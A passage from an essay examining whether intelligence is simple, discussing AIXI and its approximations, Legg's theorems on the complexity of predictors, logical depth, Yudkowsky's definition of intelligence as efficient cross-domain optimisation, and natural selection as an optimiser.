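Leike and Hutter agree that these contrived computers should count as unnatural. An ordinary programming language has no short program for an environment that sends the agent to hell as soon as it does anything. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require that the chosen computer and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short translation program, but the bad computer in the example above meets this requirement. It can imitate the ordinary one with a translation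 of only 4 bits. The translation in the other direction has to describe the policy, but "do nothing" has a short description.

The same equation with the same unlimited computing power can therefore give a brilliant agent or a useless one. The equation alone doesn't specify a powerful optimiser, because somebody also has to choose U, and a sensible choice already contains some knowledge of what the world is like, even if that knowledge fits into very few bits. The useless agent isn't a counterexample to the claim that every powerful cross-domain optimiser is intelligent, because it isn't a powerful optimiser.

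AIXI could escape from a bad choice by exploring more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for several agents that learn together, still treats exploration as the remedy. It mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a candidate environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were real. Leike and Hutter discuss a drawback of exploring. An agent can be certain to do well eventually, on average, but have to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

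Another recent objection concerns the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, the factor 2^(−K) in the measure and the factor 2^(−length) in AIXI's equation lose their justification.

### An approximation, and what an agent needs to start with

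In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that computers could run in a reasonable time. Their agent samples some possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than examining them all. It also replaces AIXI's set of all programs with models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, averages over a great many of these models with little computation. If the models look back at most five binary symbols, there are 458,330 ways of deciding which of them matter, but the method needs only about six small updates for each new symbol.

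Veness and colleagues reported "encouraging results" for their agent on a variety of problems involving chance and hidden information. This is some evidence against XiXiDu's doubt that anything as simple as AIXI could lead to practical general AI, but the agent is practical because it gives up most of AIXI's generality. For example, given enough digits of pi, AIXI would presumably put most of its weight on short programs that calculate pi, while a model that looks only at recent digits would find no pattern in them.

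The measure is as hard to use as the agent. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that one can compute it only in the limit, through ever closer approximations, so turning it into a practical test isn't straightforward.

Hutter describes a case where even an ideal learner would need help. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stop forever before it can learn that it should have recharged. Hutter concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes and instincts, and often a protected childhood.

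One could also give AIXI all the knowledge and special methods it needs as its first observation. The equation would stay just as short, but Hutter says it would then be "cheating" to claim that AIXI contained no special-purpose algorithms. This supports the critic who laughed at the human operator in 2014. If people may put whatever they like into the input, the length of the agent's description is weak evidence of how much an intelligent machine needs to know.

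### Is AIXI intelligent?

AIXI is a much better candidate than Block's table. Nobody has worked out its replies in advance, and it can deal with environments that nobody has thought of, so the objection that the table can't go beyond its rows doesn't apply to AIXI. If its rewards depended on multiplying numbers, it would soon give a lot of weight to the programs that do long multiplication, and those programs have states that correspond to the carried 4.

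Block might still not be satisfied. If AIXI were talking to a person, some of the programs in its sum would describe that person in great detail. Perhaps those programs would think, but Block distinguishes between having thoughts and calculating what somebody else would think, and AIXI itself would only be adding up weights and comparing totals. Similarly, when AIXItl picks an intelligent program's suggestion, the intelligence might belong to that program, while AIXItl does little more than run and compare programs. AIXItl does find the program itself, so its intelligence isn't quite borrowed like the jukebox's. Whether finding it by exhaustive search is enough to satisfy Block depends on what his "richness" requires.

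The commenter who brought up giant look-up tables in 2014 had a different complaint, that an unrealisable theory can't tell us what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter have a good reply, which is that it is better to have an ideal definition and imperfect tests. They give the example of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so no practical test can establish that a sequence is random. But if mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

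Randomness also shows that a short definition can have complicated instances. One sentence can define a random sequence, but the digits of such a sequence have nearly the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity. Similarly, a one-line definition of the best possible action doesn't imply that anything able to find good actions is simple. Hutter concedes that intelligence "could be something complicated", because evolution may have stored information in our genes that no short program could rediscover in a reasonable time. If so, it might be impossible to get from a simple definition of intelligence to an efficient program.

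AIXItl avoids this difficulty because it is a short program as well as a short definition. It would take far too long to run, but philosophers who accept Block's impossibly large look-up table as a counterexample can't consistently dismiss AIXItl for being impractical.

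## How complex a computable predictor must be

The 2014 critic said that simple optimisers can hardly be called intelligent, but gave no argument. Legg had already published something close to one in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He proved that Solomonoff's method of prediction, which no computer can run, has no computable relative that is both short and nearly as powerful. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of Kolmogorov complexity must itself be roughly that complex, a limit that AIXI avoids only because it is incomputable.

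### Doing the opposite

Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess at the next bit. It can use as much time, memory and data as it needs. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one.

One very simple predictor repeats the last bit it saw, and guesses 0 at the start. To defeat it, run it and write down the opposite of each guess:

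| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A rule that repeats the bit from two places back learns this sequence but fails on 11001100…. A rule that repeats the bit from four places back learns both sequences but fails on 11110000 11110000….

The trick works against any predictor p. If p(x) is its guess after the string x, the defeating sequence is

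x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

A program for this sequence needs a copy of p and some fixed instructions, c bits long, for running p and reversing its answers. The sequence is therefore barely more complex than the predictor:

K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n. It doesn't learn the defeating sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. This gives

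n < K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c, and therefore K(p) > n − c

If the instructions take 100 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 must have a complexity of more than 900.

Guessing at random does not help the predictor, because the defeating program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to choose and output that one. The predictor then does no better than tossing a coin. The underlying difficulty is older than Legg's paper. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes it as a conflict between two demands for computability and traces it to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

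The theorem applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits.

### What the extra bits are for

Legg also proved that powerful predictors exist and need hardly more than n bits. His example stores a number h, the count of programs of at most n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and predicts that program's next bit. Without h, there would be no way to tell when to stop running the programs, because some get stuck and never print another bit. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021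 bits when n is 1,000, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

Nearly all the complexity of this predictor is therefore in one number, the count of programs that never stop printing. People who think intelligence is complicated usually have in mind things like knowledge of the world or many specialised skills. Legg's theorem doesn't show that a predictor needs any of these.

Another of Legg's results supports the view that intelligence is simple. One short predictor learns every sequence that can be computed quickly enough. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the bits seen. It eventually learns any sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. This limit is generous because it doubles with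 every bit. The program that generates the sequence can be a million bits long, even though the predictor is short. Legg concludes that the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are "practically impossible to compute".

The short predictor is about as impractical as AIXItl. After 50 bits, it may have to run 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, a total of about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing one bit takes almost no time. By such a measure, the predictor is not simple, and no predictor can learn every sequence up to a complexity much greater than its own. So the theorem supports the critic of 2014 much more if complexity includes running time than if it includes only length.

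### What nobody can prove

Legg's last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express claims such as "p learns every sequence up to complexity n", there is a number m such that the system can't prove any true claim of this kind when n is greater than m.

This is because a short program could search through all proofs in the system until it found one that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then print that predictor. The program contains only a description of the system, instructions for searching, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. The predictor it prints therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity. But if the proof is right, the predictor's complexity must be about n. For large n, these can't both be true, so the search never finds a proof. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for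 reasonable choices of system and universal computer.

He concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, and that mathematics is limited in what it can tell us about intelligent systems in general. The second claim goes too far. His own short predictor provably learns every sequence that takes little enough computation to generate, so mathematicians can prove a great deal about predictors of practical interest. They can't prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to complexity 1,000, but those include sequences that no real machine could generate.

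### The data that learners actually meet

Legg's theorem shows that every computable predictor fails in at least one case. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem shows that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling data with yes or no, every learning method gets 50% of the unseen cases right. People often infer from this that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real data are nothing like the average over all possible data. Nearly all possible sets of labels look random and can't be compressed, so there is nothing in them to learn. To show that real labels are different, they compressed them using trained neural networks. A network gives each possible label a probability, and the more probable labels can be given shorter codes. If the coded labels and the network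 together take up less space than the plain list, the labels must contain a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels for most of the data tables they tried, and also for collections of small photographs.

They then turned tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements into pictures, with one pixel for each column, and trained networks designed for images on them. Such networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated. The networks still predicted the labels well. A mathematical bound based on how compressible the trained networks are accounted for most of this success.

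Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters tended to produce repetitive strings, so part of the bias must come from the design of the network.

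Even if someone has to choose a learning method for each problem, the choice takes little information. Picking one of 100 million methods takes only about 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues imagine testing that many methods on 20,000 examples and keeping the best. With a probability of more than 99%, that method's accuracy on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result.

This is a good answer to the usual lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem. It supports the claim that one fairly simple learner can do well in many domains, although predicting delays from a table is far from general intelligence. It doesn't answer Legg's argument, however, because the sequences on which simple predictors fail are also simple. The alternating sequence, for example, has very low complexity, yet the rule of repeating the last bit fails on it. Even if all the data in the world had low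 complexity, any given learner could still fail on some of it.

A better answer to Legg is that something in the environment has to build the defeating sequence, by working out what the predictor will predict and then doing the opposite. There is no reason to expect the weather to do this, but an opponent might. In a game where one player wins by guessing whether the other will show heads or tails, the other player can win every round with a copy of the guesser's program. Real learners can also fail on simple patterns without an opponent. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, which prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

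### A civilisation in 400 bits

Kolmogorov complexity may also be the wrong sense of "simple" for this dispute. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that the whole universe might have a complexity of only about 500 bits, if the laws of physics can be written in that many. The Earth alone would have far more, because a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where to find it.

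He then imagines a 400-bit program that, with unlimited memory, simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. The civilisation's discoveries add nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity, which is still 400 bits. By Legg's theorem, there must be a sequence only slightly more complex than that which the civilisation can't learn to predict. Nobody would call it unintelligent for this reason, so learning to predict every sequence up to a high complexity can't be a requirement for intelligence.

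Yudkowsky was answering people who argued that an AI cut off from the world could never improve itself, because a closed system can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity. They relied on a theorem much like Legg's, about programs that determine whether other programs will stop. If such a program is right about all programs up to a certain size, that size can't be much greater than its own complexity. Yudkowsky replied that this sets only an upper limit on ability, and that more complexity doesn't necessarily bring more ability, since "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also increases complexity. He said he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 internal states could give the right answer for every machine with up to 50. Under Legg's theorem too, an extremely complex predictor may still be a very bad one.

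A commenter on the essay thought the example was evidence against Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of simplicity. There is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can go through all formal proofs until it finds one that proves the theorem. Mathematicians who saw this proof wouldn't call it simple, and telling them about the short program wouldn't change their minds. The commenter asked why "simple" should mean low Kolmogorov complexity.

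The physicist Charles Bennett's measure of logical depth separates such a proof from things that are simple in the ordinary sense. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) describes it briefly. An object is deep if every program that produces it quickly is much longer than it needs to be. More exactly, it is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits.

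| | A million zeros | A million digits from a die | A million digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | very low | high | very low |
| Quickest program without waste | a short loop | a copy of the list | a calculation |
| Logical depth | low | low | higher |

One could also print the digits of pi quickly by copying them from a stored list, but the list would be extremely wasteful, because a far shorter program could replace it. The digits therefore contain evidence of a calculation. The abstract of Bennett's original paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), also lists the human body as an object with evidence of a long history, and a perfect crystal and a gas as objects without it.

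Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it would start a long calculation when run on a computer, and notes that such an object doesn't contain evidence that anyone has done the calculation. AIXItl and the 400-bit program fit this description well. A human brain, by contrast, is presumably deep, because evolution and learning have already done much of the computation. Bennett also proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. If practical intelligence requires depth, a short and shallow program can't produce it quickly.

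Depth isn't a measure of intelligence, though. A single DNA molecule is deep, and a printout of pi is somewhat deep. Because depth depends only on the object, a table of Aunt Bertha's replies would be equally deep whether a compiler had computed it or the same symbols had come together by chance. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) argues that some highly organised objects are shallow, because their organisation lies in information that a program can simply copy out. Enough work can prove that an object is deep, but nobody can prove that one is shallow.

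### Short hypotheses and weak ones

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, makes a different objection to judging intelligence by simplicity. He argues that simplicity is a property of how a hypothesis is written, while success in new cases depends on what the hypothesis allows. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* similarly objects that Solomonoff's method depends on the syntax of a hypothesis and ignores what it implies about the world.

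In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the known examples, meaning the one that allows the most possibilities. The hypothesis "all things are blue crabs" is short, but it rules out almost everything. In one of his examples, a language contains six complete descriptions of a situation, and two hypotheses fit the known cases. One has a single symbol and allows two descriptions, and the other has two symbols and allows four. Bennett's learner picks the two-symbol hypothesis, whereas a learner that prefers short hypotheses picks the single symbol.

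He compared the two methods on very small sums. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, so there were only 16 examples of addition and 16 of multiplication. The program saw some of them and had to find a rule that restored a missing bit in all 16. The percentages show how often it succeeded completely:

| Examples seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
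|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. Bennett's next paper calls this an improvement of 110–500%, but succeeding 1.1 times as often is an improvement of only 10%. The factor of five compares success rates of 5% and 1%, and at rates that low a few lucky trials make a large difference. The results for 14 examples are more convincing, but the tasks are tiny. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, the kind of assumption that Goldblum and colleagues reject for real data.

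Simple hypotheses do tend to work well in practice, and *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) tries to explain why. If a language had a symbol for every possible fact, any hypothesis could be stated with one symbol, and all hypotheses would be equally simple. Real languages have a limited number of symbols, and people design them so that versatile ideas get short names. Bennett thinks natural selection does something similar in living things. Short hypotheses would then succeed because they tend to be weak, not because they are short.

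This adds to Leike and Hutter's worry about the choice of universal computer, but it doesn't make complexity an illusion for programs. Every computer has few short programs, so the choice of computer can determine which things have short descriptions but can't give everything one.

### Many principles or one

Yudkowsky's earlier paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", which seems to conflict with the idea of a 400-bit civilisation. On this view, a mind consists of many specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body, which stops working without a heart. He wrote that "simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI", and blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. On his view, such a principle wouldn't be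 enough to build a mind, just as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

Legg's theorem does not confirm this view, although both conclude that powerful systems must be complex. Legg's predictor needs extra bits to specify how many programs run forever, and it has no use for specialised parts. Yudkowsky's 2002 view describes how a mind is organised, so it is also compatible with the 2008 essay. The minds in the simulated civilisation could have thousands of interdependent parts, even though a 400-bit program would eventually produce them all. Yudkowsky also warned in 2002 that complexity for its own sake is "worse than useless", which anticipates the bucket of random bits.

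Yudkowsky's attack on single methods looks weaker now. He wrote that neural networks can be trained on many kinds of problem but are no substitute for intelligence. Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers have since taken over tasks that once needed separately designed systems. However, a short training program can produce an enormous network, which may contain many specialised parts that nobody designed. The minds in Yudkowsky's imaginary civilisation arose in a similar way. In his 2008 essay, he traces all the civilisation's mathematics back to natural selection, which follows the rule "keep what works".

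## Natural selection as a simple optimiser

Unlike Block's table and AIXI, natural selection is a process that exists. Its rule is "keep what works", and it requires only that organisms copy themselves, that the copies vary slightly, and that some variants leave more copies than others. None of these conditions is specific to air, water or light, yet the process has produced wings, gills and eyes. Natural selection is therefore simple to state and solves problems in many domains.

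This makes natural selection a good test of the sufficiency claim, that any cross-domain optimiser with a short specification is intelligent once it has enough computing power. Most people wouldn't call natural selection intelligent. If they are right, the claim is false, and the counterexample is small enough to exist in our universe. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty in 2008 and put the word "efficient" into his definition of intelligence, partly so that natural selection wouldn't look as intelligent as humans.

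### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Measuring optimisation power in bits requires a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them, so that one can calculate how often a random choice would do at least as well as the outcome achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the power is −log₂ (2/8), or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

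Yudkowsky applies the measure to a Toyota Corolla in *Optimization*. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, so the Corolla is highly optimised, although better cars are possible. He notes that audiences often mistake this for the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. Shaking wouldn't, but natural selection can, because it keeps lucky changes and adds to them.

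A toy example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a machine has 20 levers, each of which can be up or down, and works best in exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 positions. Someone who sets all the levers at random will need about a million trials to find it. Now suppose the machine runs a little better for each correct lever. Start with ten levers wrong, move one lever at random, and move it back if the machine gets worse. When k levers are wrong, the chance of correcting one is k/20, so the expected number of trials is

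20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 ≈ 59

Both searches end in the same position and score 20 bits. The second is much faster because partial successes are visible. If the machine did nothing until all 20 levers were right, there would be no improvements to keep, and moving one lever at a time would be no better than guessing.

The measure also depends on what counts as chance. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" are. If they are random arrangements of atoms, every newborn rabbit scores an enormous number of bits. If they are random mutations of its parents' genes, and one in a thousand such mutations is at least as good as the one that spreads, natural selection gets 10 bits for the improvement.

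The outcomes of natural selection can be hard to rank. Selection favours whatever reproduces best, but gene A may replace B, B may replace C, and C may replace A. Yudkowsky says that one can't interpret a process as optimising while it follows such a cycle. A commenter replied that a prisoner who can choose food, water or a book every few hours will also vary the choice, without being inconsistent. The same may be true of the genes, since each may reproduce best when its rival is common, but then there is no fixed ranking by which to score the result.

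### Why Deep Blue and the beaver fail

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, published on 28 October 2008, is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Each adjective adds a requirement beyond raw optimisation power.

The "cross-domain" requirement excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves per second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have switched the computer off. That takes only one bit of optimisation, but Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

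Natural selection works across domains. It produced both the bee and the beaver, and it acts on anything that affects reproduction, through any chain of cause and effect. So only the word "efficient" can exclude it from the definition of intelligence. Natural selection tests designs by letting organisms live and die, whereas an engineer can reject most bad designs without building them. Where quality varies smoothly from one design to the next, natural selection moves to slightly better neighbouring designs, while a person can calculate the slope and curvature and jump further. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products "overwhelmingly superior to biology".

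He also described evolution as design with an intelligence of zero. That is an exaggeration by his own measure, because a search with no intelligence should do no better than guessing. In the lever example, a search that kept improvements took 59 trials instead of a million.

### Bits per trial

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopted this as a working definition, while admitting that it was imprecise. If the only resource is the number of trials or actions, some examples come out like this:

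| System | Bits | Trials or actions | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search for a one-in-a-million target | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |
| A better method for the same target | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Moving one lever at a time and keeping improvements | 20 | 59 | 0.34 |
| A light switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Natural selection achieves very little optimisation per experiment. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can represent at most 6 × 10⁹ bits of optimisation, and it reaches that maximum only if exactly one sequence would work. Dividing the maximum by 10⁴⁴ experiments gives 6 × 10⁻³⁵ bits per experiment. Adding ten million other species, with equally long genomes that have nothing in common, raises this to only 6 × 10⁻²⁸.

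But the light switch scores highest, because it puts a room into the preferred one of two states with a single action. Its score is five times that of an engineer who finds a one-in-a-million design in 100 trials. The ratio alone therefore gives high scores to trivial devices.

The number of bits per trial also depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose that Deep Blue examines 200 million positions a second for three minutes and then plays the best of 35 legal moves. That is at most 5.1 bits for 36 billion positions, or about 10⁻¹⁰ bits per position, which is far worse than the random search. If only moves on the real board count as trials, Deep Blue gets 5.1 bits per trial and scores higher than the light switch.

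*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a LessWrong summary, describes Yudkowsky's second measure of efficiency as dividing a system's power by the optimisation already done on it. This would lower the light switch's score, because people designed it, but it would also lower the score of those people, who are the product of those 10⁴⁴ experiments. Natural selection started by accident, so there is nothing to divide its power by, and it would have the best score.

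The definition therefore has to rely on breadth to exclude the light switch. Averaged over a thousand domains, a switch that scores 1 in one domain and 0 in the rest gets 0.001, while an engineer who scores 0.2 in half of them gets 0.1. But the formula has no rule for counting domains. A beaver looks versatile if streams, rivers and lakes count as separate domains, but narrow if all building counts as one.

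MIRI suggests in a footnote that one could measure intelligence by averaging performance over a standard set of goals and environments, with a penalty for using resources. This is close to Legg and Hutter's measure. MIRI would give more weight to what matters to us, such as science rather than abstract painting, and the solar system rather than the inside of a black hole. This would give the light switch a definite score, but only because people had already decided which abilities count. That reliance on human choices is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish for a definition that isn't parochial to humans. He compares IQ tests to a "Fly-Q" test for aeroplanes, based on the abilities of the average pigeon.

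### Ten million bits from a few lines of code

In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter called Toby gives an example that is even more awkward for the measure. He compares two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output, making all neighbouring bits the same and producing an MP3 file of a nice song. Only two strings complete the first task, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings encode nice songs, so the song scores less. But writing a song is much harder than printing ten million zeros, which takes a few lines of code.

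Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because our minds see the solution without noticeable effort. If we could only submit random strings and be told whether each was right, the first task would be the harder of the two. He concluded that how impressive a solution looks to humans is more complicated than optimisation power, and he wanted to start with the simpler idea. For example, Deep Blue was one piece of work for its programmers, although it has to find good moves again in every game.

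This is a fair defence of the measure, but it still allows a trivial program to get a huge score. Yudkowsky also relied on breadth, adding that we prefer to talk about optimisation when a system succeeds at several problems, since with only one, the output may be as short to state as the goal.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense. He proposed instead a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. One could then ask how much more a system would achieve with a little more time or memory, and which of its features should be called intelligence.

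Random search shows why he had a point. The best of N random trials is typically about a one-in-N result, so

power ≈ log₂ N

With 100 trials, this is 6.6 bits, or 0.066 bits per trial. With a million trials, it is 19.9 bits, or 0.00002 bits per trial. The ratio falls by a factor of more than 3,000, although the method is equally unintelligent in both cases. A production function would give the whole curve of bits against trials, for comparison with the curves of other methods.

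Yudkowsky admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that his division was "handwaving". In his own counterexample, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, since doubling the number of trials in a random search adds only one bit. However, he doubted that production functions would do better. Asking how much output an extra unit of input brings is also a kind of division, and it works best when the units are interchangeable. If somebody draws on a thousand different memories to write an essay, it isn't clear how much input they used or how much output they produced.

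Economists usually solve this problem with market prices, but those prices depend on the judgments of people in the market, and Yudkowsky wanted to measure those people's intelligence too. A system's choices are not a reliable guide to what resources are worth either. If a machine gives up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the machine may be using its processor badly.

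He was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This ordering doesn't rank systems whose curves cross, but it may be enough to compare humans with natural selection. We can't test this directly, because nobody can give engineers 3.85 billion years. But engineers can use natural selection's method as well as their own, by making random changes and keeping the best, as chemists do when they breed better enzymes. So with the same resources, engineers should rarely do worse than natural selection.

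However, the ordering no longer gives natural selection a score, and it sets no point below humans at which a system stops being intelligent. It also ranks AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, only against other systems with unlimited computing power. We can therefore use the word "efficient" to rank natural selection below us, but we need a further reason to call it unintelligent.

### Power, thrift and deadlines

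Hanson also objected that it wasn't clear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which let people achieve unlikely goals too. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can do far more than Einstein by typing a few characters, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Dwarkesh Patel returned to this problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, and somebody asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had defined power rather than intelligence. Presidents have power because millions of people accept the authority of their governments, while Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor.

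Dividing by resources seems to help here, since a president or the owner of a huge bank account has many resources. But this works only if resources include money, authority and useful secrets. If they include every advantage except intelligence, the definition is circular.

Others thought that the definition of intelligence shouldn't include efficient use of resources. One commenter argued that we would call a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader more intelligent than a phone that thinks like a second-grader, even if the phone used a thousandth of the resources. This seems right as a description of how people ordinarily use the word. People do admire quick thinking, but they rarely ask how much energy it took.

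Adding deadlines to the goals would disqualify the table of conversations, with no need for a separate efficiency condition, but natural selection is harder to exclude. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within days, before chemists have found a replacement. Whether natural selection meets its deadlines depends on who sets them and for which organism.

### Does natural selection learn?

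Some biologists and computer scientists think natural selection is more capable than the fixed method described so far, which makes blind changes and keeps the good ones. Organisms differ in evolvability, their capacity to produce useful variation, and evolvability can itself evolve. Sexual reproduction combines changes from two parents, some organisms mutate more under stress, and some genes can move around the genome. One of Yudkowsky's commenters concluded from such examples that evolution "learns how to learn", and called it a very alien form of intelligence.

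Kounios (2020), in *The Evolution of Evolvability*, presents the hypothesis that life is so diverse largely because evolution has become better at innovating. As evidence, *Experiments with Cascading Design* notes that two billion years of mostly single-celled life came before the Cambrian explosion, and that more complex organisms have varied much more radically in the 542 million years since. The number of mammal families has also grown exponentially since the extinction of the dinosaurs. But the number would grow exponentially even if each family kept splitting at a constant rate, so this is poor evidence that evolution has speeded up. The extinction also left mammals a lot of room to diversify.

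Computer scientists can select for evolvability directly. *Evolvability ES* (2019) introduces an algorithm that looks for individuals whose random mutants behave in as many different ways as possible. This shows that a search can improve evolvability, but people chose that objective. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce now, and their descendants' ability to adapt comes too late to help them.

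An experiment with bacteria suggests how evolution might overcome this. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey required populations to switch repeatedly between two forms. Lineages that failed to produce the required form died out, and successful ones replaced them. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated about 10,000 times as often as before, so it could switch quickly. Selection among lineages therefore made useful mutations more likely. In a sense, the bacteria had learned that their environment kept changing back, though this would not help them with a new kind of challenge.

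Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry make a more general case in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). They compare the interactions between genes to the connections in a neural network. In a simple learning network, connections grow stronger between units that are often active together. Natural selection can likewise favour interactions that make traits vary together when the combination has been useful.

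Suppose an animal has four legs, each of which can be long or short, and it walks well only if they all match. If mutations set each length independently, only 2 of the 16 combinations let it walk well. If selection has favoured a shared control for all four legs, every mutation of that control produces matching legs. The animal's development now contains some information about what worked in the past, so random mutations no longer have random effects. Watson and Szathmáry think this kind of learning may help explain why evolution's designs look so intelligent.

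This weakens the contrast between a student who abstracts and a process that only makes blind changes. The shared control is a modest abstraction because it treats four legs as one thing. But it took many generations to evolve, and it helps only while matching legs are useful.

Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani found a mathematical connection in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014). The multiplicative weights algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options, such as the advice of different experts. It gives each option a weight pᵢ and updates the weights after every round:

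new pᵢ = pᵢ × (1 + s·gᵢ) ÷ total

Here gᵢ is how well option i did, s is a small number that controls the speed of learning, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Over many rounds, the algorithm does almost as well as the best single option, even though nobody knows at the start which one that is.

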